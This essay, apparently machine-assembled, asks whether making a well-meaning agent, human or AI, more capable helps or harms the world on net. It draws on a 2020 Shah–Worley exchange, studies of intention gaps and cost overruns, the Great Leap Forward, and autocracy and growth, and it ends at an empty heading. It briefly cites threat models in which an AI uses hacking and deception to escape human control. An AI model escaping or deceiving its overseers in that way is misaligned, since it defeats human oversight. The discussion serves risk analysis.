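# Human agency limits and the net effect of more capable AI agents

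## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

People pursue their goals unreliably. They procrastinate, change their minds halfway and work against each other, and much of what they set out to do never happens. Some writers on AI risk think this weakness protects the world as well as holding it back, because people who achieve little also do little damage. On that view, an agent without human limits, especially an advanced AI system, could do great harm despite good intentions. Others think such an agent would foresee most of its errors and make the world much better off. The disagreement is about *net impact*, the expected value of everything the agent does, good and bad, compared with a world in which it never gained the extra ability.

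A short exchange from 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, shows what the dispute is about. Gordon Seidoh Worley had argued that researchers need to understand human values much better before they can align AI, that is, get it to do what people want. Rohin Shah, who now heads safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, replied that his friends are as confused about human values as anyone, yet superintelligent AI systems that resembled them sounded broadly fine to him. Worley thought the friends seem safe only because they can't push their goals very far. Shah then asked him whether the world would be better off if a friend became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everyone except themselves and a laptop with a working internet connection.

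Worley expected the world to be worse off if a well-meaning friend became ten times as intelligent. He argued that humans are not very good at reliably achieving things, even if they look impressive next to other animals. Their many actions mostly cancel out, leaving a small gain or a small loss. A smarter friend would be more effective, so their ineffectiveness would no longer limit the harm if they were even slightly wrong about how to do good. He had in mind rulers whose well-meant plans went badly. He granted that a smarter friend, unlike a ruler who merely has more power, also gets better at thinking through consequences, but he doubted that this would be enough to offset the added harm.

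Shah did not share the intuition. He wrote that a well-intentioned superintelligent system could certainly make mistakes, but probably not existentially catastrophic ones, and that a system can make a harmful mistake and still do more good than harm.

The two gifts in the puzzle differ more than the exchange suggests. Extra intelligence improves the friend's foresight as well as increasing what they can do. The ability to stop time gives them as long as they like to think and act, with nobody able to object until they have finished, but it doesn't make them more intelligent. Worley answered the intelligence version, which is the harder one for him.

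### Agency, intelligence and power

*Agency* is the ability to choose and carry out actions that reliably bring about a goal. It comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) splits it into seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. On this account, even a sponge larva has some agency. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, predict and find solutions, whether or not one has goals of one's own. *Power* is the resources, permissions and position that let an agent's choices change the world. *Capability* is what an agent's intelligence and agency together enable it to do.

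An agent can be intelligent without having power, like a brilliant adviser whom nobody listens to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars on its own. Both could run on the same underlying model and differ only in their permissions. The paper rates such differences by combining how much control an agent has with where it acts: in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries only, or directly in the physical world. A little direct control over physical things gets the same rating as moderate control exercised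 through people.

Bengio and colleagues use "agency" more broadly, to cover intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system, or roughly its power) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they have in mind, so they propose a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Shah's friend, being human, already has goals, and on that case their view is closer to Worley's. They think superhuman abilities could be a serious danger in an agent with ordinary human moral flaws or an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation.

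Intelligence and agency may not be so easy to separate. Chai and Railton argue that the two evolved together, because an agent learns by acting and noticing where the outcome differs from what it expected. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it improved as they removed human input. Worley's argument depends on something like this link, because it assumes that a smarter friend is also a more effective one. But the link is at most a tendency, since AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins extremely well and takes no actions.

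### Errors in values and errors in understanding

An *error in values* is a difference between what an agent aims at and what is good, or what the people it serves want. A fund manager who steers clients into bad funds for the commission makes this kind of error. An *error in understanding* is a false belief about the world or about the consequences of an action. A powerful official makes this kind if he sincerely wants to end a bread shortage but wrongly believes that a price cap will fill the shops. A rough test is whether being told the truth would change what the agent does. The official would change course, but the fund manager would not, because he already knew the funds were bad.

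It is harder to tell a wrong aim from a false belief when the belief is about what somebody wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, imagines an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant could be aiming at the wrong thing (apples), or at the right thing (what the employer wants) under a false belief. Christiano takes the second reading. He uses "aligned" to describe motives, so better knowledge would make this assistant more useful but no more aligned. He allows that the other reading is defensible.

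*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, makes a similar distinction. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system does not know it is causing harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, however. It counts a model as misaligned even if training has taught the model to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good, whereas Christiano allows an aligned system to make moral errors.

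The distinction matters because Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They also list better capabilities among the remedies. This is close to what Shah told Worley in 2020, but it would have done little to persuade Worley. The good safety record comes from humans, and Worley argues that human mistakes stay small because humans are ineffective. The strategy also covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work, so it doesn't extend to the friend in the puzzle.

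Neither man seems to have changed his view much since. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people, even with no additional effort from those then working on long-term risks. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment is plausible, but that no argument he has seen shows it to be the default outcome. He does not base this on the good behaviour of current models, which he considers weak evidence about superhuman ones. Worley, in a July 2026 post, *endogenous alignment*, argues that training by outside reward and correction cannot align an AI robustly enough to produce a superintelligence that doesn't kill people. He thinks the system would need its own motives for staying aligned, as adults have guilt and shame. Both now talk mainly about errors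 in values, while the friend puzzle was at least half about errors in understanding.

### Larger effects, wider spread, worse average

Worley described power as giving a ruler's mistakes more impact, more variance and worse outcomes. These are separate claims, and only the last is about whether the world is better off.

Suppose an ordinary friend takes on one project a year. Six times in ten it succeeds and adds 3 units of value to the world; otherwise it fails and costs 2. The average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1. Now multiply the friend's power by ten and leave their judgement alone. If *X* is the outcome of a project and *k* the multiplier, then

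E[*kX*] = *k* E[*X*] and Var[*kX*] = *k*² Var[*X*].

If every impact grows tenfold, the average rises from +1 to +10 and the variance grows a hundredfold. Scaling up alone therefore cannot turn a friend who does good on average into one who does harm on average. That could happen only if losses grew faster than gains or became more likely.

| The friend | Chance of success | Gain | Loss | Expected value | Standard deviation |
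|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2.45 |
| Ten times the power, same judgement | 60% | 30 | 20 | +10 | 24.5 |
| Same, but losses grow fifty-fold | 60% | 30 | 100 | −22 | 63.7 |
| Same losses, better foresight | 90% | 30 | 100 | +17 | 39.0 |

The invented numbers in the last two rows illustrate the dispute. If losses grow fifty-fold while gains grow tenfold, the powerful friend does harm on average unless their failure rate also drops from 40% to below about 23%. Shah expects it to drop that far, and Worley doesn't. One reason to expect losses to outgrow gains is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone pursues it hard. But the claim that losses will outgrow gains needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from a powerful agent having large effects.

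Irreversible failures change the calculation because, besides the 20 units lost in an ordinary failure, they destroy everything that would have come later. Suppose the world produces 100 units of value a year without the friend. With the ordinary friend it produces 101, or 10,100 over a century. The powerful friend raises this to 110 a year but adds a 1% chance each year of a disaster that ends everything permanently. The expected total for the century falls to about 6,900, even though every year without a disaster is better than before. For the powerful friend to match the ordinary one over the century, the yearly risk would have to be no more than roughly 0.17%, and over a longer period it would have to be lower still.

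A friend who is right nearly all the time can still be too risky to rely on if the rare mistakes are serious enough, and a good average so far can't rule this out. Bengio and colleagues ask readers to consider the likelihood of a harm separately from its severity for a similar reason. They expect both to rise with an AI agent's capability, because an agent needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape human control, and further skills increase the damage it could do afterwards.

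### The argument, step by step

Worley never numbered his premises. Laid out in order, and with the gap in the arithmetic filled, they come to something like this:

1. Humans are weak agents, who in absolute terms do not reliably achieve what they aim at.
2. This weakness limits the harm their errors do, because most of their moves cancel out and the remainder is small (the *buffering claim*).
3. Greater intelligence brings greater agency, and with it larger effects on the world.
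4. No agent has exactly the right values and beliefs, and as its effects grow, the harm from what is wrong grows faster than the good from what is right, or becomes irreversible.
5. A more intelligent agent's better foresight or better values do not make up for this. (The *offset claim* is that they do.)
6. Nothing outside the agent reliably confines it to beneficial actions.
7. Therefore making an agent much more capable makes the world worse in expectation.

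Psychologists and historians can test the claims about people in premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 could be false if smarter agents turn out to be no more single-minded, or if the humans and institutions around them determine the pace. Worley left the second half of premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Shah mostly disputed premise 5, though he also challenged the conclusion by asking whether Worley would then prefer his friends to be dumber.

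Worley supported premise 5 with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, the friend's values need not improve as they get smarter. But the thesis gives no reason to expect their foresight to lag behind their intelligence, and predicting consequences is a large part of intelligence. The premise is therefore much stronger for errors in values than for errors in understanding.

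Shah chose a friend for his example because a friend starts out with roughly decent human values, which a trained AI system may not have. He said he judges his friends by their behaviour and also by what he knows about how humans work in general. For an AI he would want comparable knowledge, such as what its training rewards and how it answers test questions while it is still weak enough to understand. Worley replied that even with that knowledge, the gap between what people can measure and what they care about would stay large. Someone could accept Shah's verdict on the friend and still agree with Worley about the AI.

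## How well do humans pursue their goals, and do their errors cancel out?

Worley took it as fairly obvious that humans are not very good at reliably achieving things. Anna Salamon had argued the point at more length in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. She starts with an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. The failure is unsurprising, because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Salamon thinks adults miss their goals for much the same reason. Most courses of action achieve very little, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard toward the few that work. Her post responds to a puzzle about a would-be comedian who trains by watching old *Garfield* cartoons because they feel connected to his ambition.

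Salamon grants that people have goals in a limited sense. They tell stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that fit the story, and feel glad or disappointed at the result. But there are eight things they do not do automatically:

- ask what they are trying to achieve;
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and track their progress;
- become curious about information that would help;
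- gather that information, for example by finding out how others reached the same goal;
- test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and note which work;
- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best;
- check that they really want the goal, and settle their doubts in advance;
- use their surroundings and company to keep themselves motivated.

She says "automatically" because she thinks people can train themselves to do better. She thinks they fall short because humans reason in words much better than they steer their own motivation. A person can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still not want to step on it. She supports this with everyday examples, such as people who type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing course. Psychologists have since measured parts of what she describes.

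### Intentions and plans

Researchers usually measure how well people pursue their goals by asking what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour, from ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. In experiments that changed people's intentions, which are a harder test, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, about a third of a standard deviation. The paper concludes that people carry out roughly half of their intentions.

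The estimate of one half may be a little too pessimistic. As Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the cross‐section*, many studies ask about a vague intention, such as exercising regularly over the next six months, and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. This mismatch makes intentions look less effective than they are. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 survey of 1,670 students, 35% of those who intended to exercise regularly reported that they were not doing so. People can also narrow the gap with little effort and without becoming more intelligent. Across 94 studies, making a plan of the form "if this situation arises, I will do that" improved people's success by about 0.65 standard deviations compared with only intending to act.

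Most of the gap comes from people who meant to act and then did nothing. This is a different kind of protection from the one Worley describes. If people carry out half their plans, they do about half the good and half the harm they otherwise would, but this reduction doesn't come from their errors cancelling out. As with the friend's tenfold power, changing the scale alone cannot turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse.

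People can also be too slow to give up. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) review laboratory evidence that people cling to goals once they have chosen them. In one experiment, people who chose a goal before learning what it would require tended to keep it afterwards, even though they had not yet put anything into it. The researchers argue that this stubbornness is often useful because it saves the effort of reconsidering, protects plans from passing temptations and lets other people rely on them. But it can also keep people pursuing a goal that no longer serves its original purpose, in which case the human tendency to abandon goals offers no protection.

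Plans go wrong in a more regular way than intentions do. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished before record-keeping stopped had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Still, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. The students were bad at forecasting but only moderately bad at achieving what they wanted, since nearly all of them finished a thesis, which is a fairly demanding goal.

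### Large projects and social programs

Organizations can hire specialists and check their work, but their forecasts go wrong too. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 1% for solar farms, 15% for roads, 39% for rail, 120% for nuclear power plants and 233% for nuclear waste storage. Yet only about half of the projects went over budget. IT projects overran by 73% on average, although fewer than one in five overran by more than 50%, because a few very large overruns pull the average up. A project can come in at most 100% under budget but can go over by any amount, so overruns and underruns need not cancel out even when they are equally common.

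In 1967, after studying 11 development projects, the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ingenuity, so that the two mistakes offset each other. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this against data on 2,062 projects and found that it rarely happens. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, report that higher benefits failed to make up for higher costs in 80% of cases. On average, rail lines cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. There are exceptions, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than expected but brought 90% more benefit.

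These figures are weaker evidence for Worley's first premise than they look. A promoter who deliberately understates the cost of a railway to get it approved is pursuing their own goal rather well, even though taxpayers don't get what they wanted. Flyvbjerg and Bester also note that honest estimates can produce the same pattern. If governments build the projects with the best estimates, they will tend to pick those whose costs someone happened to underestimate. Overruns also only measure costs against what planners promised, and a railway can cost twice that much and still leave the country better off than no railway.

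Randomized trials come closer to measuring net impact, because they compare people in a program with similar people outside it. In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi summed up two decades of such evaluations in what he called the iron law: the expected value of any net impact assessment of a large social program is zero. Rossi called this slightly overdrawn, and later complained in *Iron Law Reconsidered* that people often misused it. The record since then is not much better. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews such trials, counts 13 large trials of established US federal programs, of which 11 found no significant benefit or a small one that soon faded. A 2015 survey that 80,000 Hours cites in *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work* found weak or no positive effects for about 90% of 90 education interventions.

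A trial can be too small to detect a real benefit, so "no significant effect" doesn't always mean no effect. But most of these programs seem to have had little effect, good or bad. At software companies, which can run trials on millions of users, helpful and harmful changes come closer to cancelling out. Ron Kohavi, who ran online experiments at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke report in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that about a third of the ideas tested there helped, a third made no difference and a third made things worse, though each had seemed good to the people who proposed it.

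### When errors cancel

Whether errors cancel depends on whether people share them. Suppose each of *n* people makes an error with two parts: a shared part *b*, the same for everyone, and an independent part that is zero on average and typically has size *σ*. If they average their judgements, the typical size of the remaining error is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*).

The independent part shrinks as one over the square root of *n*, and the shared part stays as it was. Buehler and colleagues' students provide real numbers. They were 21.6 days too optimistic on average, and the study's test statistic implies that individual errors varied around that average by about 36 days. Treat the first figure as the shared part and the second as the independent part, and imagine averaging the errors of ever more students like them:

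| Forecasts averaged | Independent part (days) | Shared part (days) | Typical total error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2 | 21.6 | 42.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

The first hundred students remove almost half of the error. Adding more barely reduces it further, because the remaining error is their shared optimism.

Shared errors matter even more because people's effects on the world add up rather than average out. The total of the independent parts grows with the square root of the number of people, while the total of the shared parts grows with the number of people. The square root of eight billion is about 90,000, so across the whole human population, a shared error 1/90,000 the size of the typical independent one would have as large a total effect.

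For errors to cancel out, people must also pool their judgements before they act, or the effects of their actions must be able to offset one another. Doctors whose dosing errors average out to zero still harm the patients who get too much or too little.

Forgetting is mostly an independent error. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Different people forget different things, so these lapses have little effect on a large office. Slips of the hand, misread instructions and bad moods are similar. But optimism about one's own plans is a shared error. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time* (2026) lists cost overruns for 19 completed Olympic Games between 1968 and 2016, ranging from 2% in Beijing to 720% in Montreal. If each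 had been equally likely to come in over or under budget, the chance of all 19 running over would be about one in 500,000. Outsiders don't share this optimism. Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take, so a planner who asks an outsider for an estimate may cancel out some of the error.

People also share errors because they learn from each other or face the same incentives. For centuries European doctors bled their patients because they had all learned the same theory of disease, and a patient with a lazy doctor was probably better off. This supports the buffering claim, since the doctors meant well and greater diligence made them more harmful. But the protection came from the doctor's laziness, not from the errors of other doctors, who were all bleeding people too.

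Worley's second premise therefore holds for only some human errors. Researchers now measure the same split in AI models. The split also gives him some support, because if one agent took over decisions that many people used to make separately, it would replace their scattered mistakes with the same mistake everywhere.

### Human reliability and human success

Other evidence suggests that humans are not such weak agents. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) notes that US drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. She similarly estimates that airline pilots make about one fatal mistake in a billion chances, and cosmetic surgeons about one in 60 million.

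The number of decisions per mile is a guess, and as commenters objected, few of those decisions are matters of life and death. Drivers make small mistakes all the time and correct them. But the safety record is impressive even without that guess. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers half a million miles, and at Vance's rate there is one death for every 200 such drivers. Commenters also gave much of the credit to engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and vehicles that make mistakes less dangerous, and noted that surgery used to be far deadlier. This seems right, but those engineers and surgeons were also humans pursuing a goal, and over several generations they succeeded in reducing deaths.

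Vance and Salamon describe different tasks. Driving is familiar, and a driver who drifts out of lane finds out within a second. Salamon's comedian may not learn for years that the cartoons were a waste of time. People are good at avoiding disaster when feedback is quick, but poor at finding the best route to a distant goal. Vance's evidence fits poorly with the buffering claim, because a car gives an ordinary person the power to kill, and the roads are fairly safe mostly because drivers and engineers are competent.

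Fast feedback also helps organizations. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that solar farms stay on budget because builders repeatedly install the same small unit. They think Chinese manufacturers, which now make over 80% of the world's solar panels, have understood this best. At Microsoft, launching every idea would achieve roughly nothing if the helpful and harmful ones were about equally strong. Testing them first and launching only the helpful third produces a steady gain. Cumulative culture works similarly over centuries, as people copy what succeeds and drop much of what fails. This process took vaccination from a country doctor's experiment in 1796 to the eradication of smallpox by 1980. Human efforts as a whole have not cancelled out to near zero, even if most individual attempts achieve little.

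The same effectiveness has done great harm that nobody intended. People burn coal, oil and gas to heat homes, travel and run factories, and they mostly succeed. The average person's emissions, between four and five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, make almost no difference to the climate. But every tonne adds to warming, so the effects accumulate instead of cancelling out. Human weakness makes this worse, because people who intend to use less energy often don't, and governments miss the targets they set.

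### People who want to do harm

Incompetence might be most valuable in people whose aims are terrible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare for mass killing, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, according to a 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, but a more competent attack could have killed many more. *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, examined 50 cases of Islamist terrorism that came to light in the United States after the September 11 attacks and found most of the plotters muddled and amateurish.

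The American cases are hard to interpret because police and informants stopped many of the plots before they could succeed or fail. Aum is better evidence, since the police did little to hinder it before 1995. But some people with murderous aims are competent. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11. Governments committed the largest mass killings of the twentieth century, and their rulers had whole organizations to carry out their orders.

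It is also easy to overestimate how much harm incompetence prevents. An airline pilot already has the skill and the means to kill hundreds of people. According to a reply under Vance's post, there were eight suspected pilot suicides in roughly a billion commercial flights over fifty years. Airlines screen their pilots, but the number must be so low mainly because hardly any pilots want to do it. Incompetence does matter for the few people who want to kill on a large scale. Shah's reply to Worley is not reassuring about them, because the better foresight that would help a well-meaning friend avoid doing harm would help a plotter do more of it.

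## What happens when one ruler can impose a plan?

Worley's main evidence comes from rulers who, unlike Aum's leaders, wanted to do good. When Shah asked for examples in the comments under Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley gave three: Stalin's collectivization of Soviet farms, the shogun Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan, and Hugo Chávez's nationalization of many Venezuelan industries. Worley believes each ruler was pursuing a goal the ruler thought laudable, not just grabbing power.

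Before he saw Worley's list of rulers, Shah predicted that he would object either that they didn't mean well or that they couldn't really impose decisions because they had to spend most of their power on keeping it. Both objections fit Worley's examples fairly well. Stalin wanted grain to pay for industry and wanted to break the peasants' independence. During the famine of 1932–33, his government kept exporting grain and stopped hungry peasants from leaving for the cities, which makes it hard to believe that it sincerely wanted to feed them. Iemitsu closed Japan in the 1630s largely because he feared that Christianity would spread and that rival lords would grow rich on foreign trade. It isn't clear that he did more harm than good, since Japan missed much of European science but had two centuries of peace. Chávez is probably the best example of the three, because he spent oil money on clinics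 and cheap food. But he also dismissed some 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike against him, and the company lost much of its expertise.

Shah then asked why nobody had undone these policies. Worley replied that people eventually got fed up with the first two, and that Venezuela was too recent to judge. The claim that people got fed up doesn't fit the history very well, since Soviet collective farms outlived Stalin by nearly forty years and Japan opened up after American warships arrived in 1853. Worley also suggested, more plausibly, that rulers and their successors kept believing the good outweighed the harm, sometimes because the truth was hard to discover. Shah's question matters because a ruler who means well and can see the results of a bad policy should want to stop it, so a bad policy that lasts for decades must have some further cause.

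### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, which Worley didn't mention, shows what can go wrong. Mao Zedong launched it in 1958 to industrialize China quickly and reorganize its farms into large communes. Between 1959 and 1961, 16.5 to 45 million people died in the deadliest famine in history. Bad weather and bad policy had reduced the harvest, and the state took a large share of what was left.

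*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) shows that this can't be the whole explanation. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had enough grain for about 2,329 calories per person per day. By the paper's deliberately cautious estimate, people needed 804 to stay alive. So there was enough food on average, but some places had far too little, and death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person.

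Their explanation is that the state aimed to take nearly everything above what rural people needed, and set each region's quota in advance. It based the quotas on harvest figures that were usually at least two years old, and did not change them when a harvest failed. The paper illustrates this with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of grain. The government expects a harvest 20% below normal one year in five, and sets fixed quotas that would give everyone equal shares on average.

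| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Taken or delivered by the state | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, but the best farming region goes hungry. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths in the real famine. Other causes, including the zeal of local party leaders, account for the rest.

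Part of the trouble was false information. A Standing Committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions about grain, and poor roads and few telephones made it hard for them to learn what was happening. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. Better foresight would have helped, because a careful planner would expect old figures to be wrong sometimes and would leave the villages some spare grain. Mao had warned party members in 1957 not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain.

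But bad incentives also made harvest reports unreliable. Officials exaggerated harvests to win promotion, or understated them to keep grain for their villages or themselves. Farmers kept none of the surplus, so they had no reason to report it honestly. The fixed quotas were partly a sensible response, because nobody gains by lying about a harvest if the quota doesn't depend on the report. A kinder and cleverer government would still have had to choose between quotas that ignored the harvest and reports it couldn't trust.

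The government's aims were also at fault. It exported grain in exchange for industrial equipment, and it mostly kept city rations above subsistence while villagers starved. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn the state took a share of the harvest about 28% higher than the year before. Many leaders didn't believe the reports of hunger, or blamed villages for failing to enforce the collective system. Mao had heard the truth and not acted on it, which would normally suggest an error in values, but he may have disbelieved it. If so, this was an error in understanding that lasted because he punished people who tried to correct it.

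The famine does give Worley some of the best evidence for the buffering claim. Villagers stayed alive by illegally eating unripe crops from the fields, and later by trading food on black markets that officials deliberately ignored. A state that enforced its rules perfectly would have killed more people. But a state equally good at finding out how much grain each village had could have avoided many of the deaths, so the effect of a more capable state depends heavily on which ability improves.

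The government didn't respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after many of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more. It kept the quota system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Harvests per person sometimes fell by 5–10% in later years, but no famine followed. The planners were not much better at forecasting than before, but they now left people enough food to survive even when their forecasts were wrong.

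### Why imposed plans fail

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott argues that the worst of these disasters need four things together. Officials simplify a complicated society so that they can count and control it, and they have great faith in scientific planning. The state is willing to use force, and the people it governs are too weak to resist. The plan then overrides practical local knowledge that never reaches the planners because nobody writes it down, such as which field floods in spring.

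Of the cases Scott discusses, Tanzania suits Worley's argument better than Soviet collectivization. Its president, Julius Nyerere, wanted to give scattered farmers schools, clinics and clean water. Between 1973 and 1976 his government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force and often onto worse land. Food production fell, and the country had to import grain. Hardly anyone doubts that Nyerere meant well, and he later left office voluntarily, so neither of Shah's predicted objections easily applies to him.

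Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often central plans fail. Some succeed, such as the government-organized campaign that eradicated smallpox. His argument does suggest that intelligence alone can help a ruler only so much, because thinking harder about a map doesn't reveal what it leaves out. But a more intelligent ruler might realize that the map is incomplete and ask the farmers what is missing.

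### Greater variance or a worse average?

A few famous disasters can't show what concentrated power does in general. Economists have mostly studied its effect on growth, for which they have figures from many countries. But growth also affects who rules, since voters and plotters remove leaders when the economy does badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy.

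They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. Chance alone makes growth differ between the two periods. If leaders matter as well, the differences should be larger than chance would produce. Suppose yearly growth typically varies by *σ*, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds *θ* to growth, and successive leaders are unrelated in quality. Over periods of *T* years, the variance of the change, divided by what chance alone would give, is

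*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²/*σ*².

They found *J* = 1.31 with *σ* about 6 percentage points, so *θ* is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats, *θ* was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where no party or legislature limited the ruler's power. They found no detectable effect among democratic leaders.

This is good evidence that unconstrained rulers have larger effects, but it doesn't show that the effects are bad. The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost zero. Growth rose by 0.4 points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 after democrats died, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since one autocrat often succeeds another, comparing growth before and after a death is also weak evidence about whether autocracy itself is worse.

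Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance*, also found that growth varies more under autocracy, both between countries and within them, and that autocracies are more likely to be among both the best and the worst performers. According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, they found that the variance was 4.5 times that of democracies, so the typical spread is about twice as wide.

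Some of this variance may come not from rulers' plans but from wars and price shocks that autocracies handle badly. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each of 650 leaders had contributed to growth, much as researchers estimate a teacher's contribution to test scores. Only about 45 had an estimated contribution distinguishable from zero. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging each leader by average growth. The quality of autocrats did seem to vary more than that of democrats, but growth in autocracies is also noisier, so autocrats were no more common among the 45 than democrats. The leader with the largest positive estimate, Seretse Khama of Botswana, was elected.

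The evidence on average growth is less settled. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democracies during a slump, so the researchers adjusted for growth in the years before each change. They estimated that becoming a democracy makes a country's GDP per person about 20% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. But a review by Democracy Action Lab, *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), concludes that democracies generally have no built-in growth advantage, though their growth is steadier.

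*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) may explain part of the disagreement. It separates autocracies in which a party or other institution limits the leader from personal regimes, in which one person or a small group holds nearly all the power. Average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with such limits and 1.37% in personal regimes. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth makes a country about 64% richer. With adjustments similar to those of Acemoglu and colleagues, only two of six measures of personal rule showed a clear penalty, so the result depends on how one defines a personal ruler. But whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personal regimes accounted for the gap.

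The record therefore shows quite clearly that outcomes vary more when one ruler can impose a plan, and they are probably worse on average where nobody can check the ruler. Greater scale alone could explain the variance but not the worse average, so something must also make the failures larger or more frequent. The fourth step of Worley's argument requires this, but bad aims could be responsible as easily as honest mistakes.

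Growth is also an incomplete measure of harm, because an economy can recover after a famine has killed many people. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) combines indicators of health, education, other public goods and careful decision-making for more than 100 countries. Autocracies had both very good and very bad growth, but they did worse than democracies across the whole range of these wider measures. The researchers conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably grew because growth served the regime, not because their rulers were unusually benevolent.

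This seems to support Shah's suspicion that few dictators mean well. But Millemaci and colleagues infer what rulers wanted from what happened under them, so a kind ruler whose health plan failed would look the same in their data as one who never cared about health. Worley's argument is about kind rulers whose plans fail.

### Did cleverer rulers do better?

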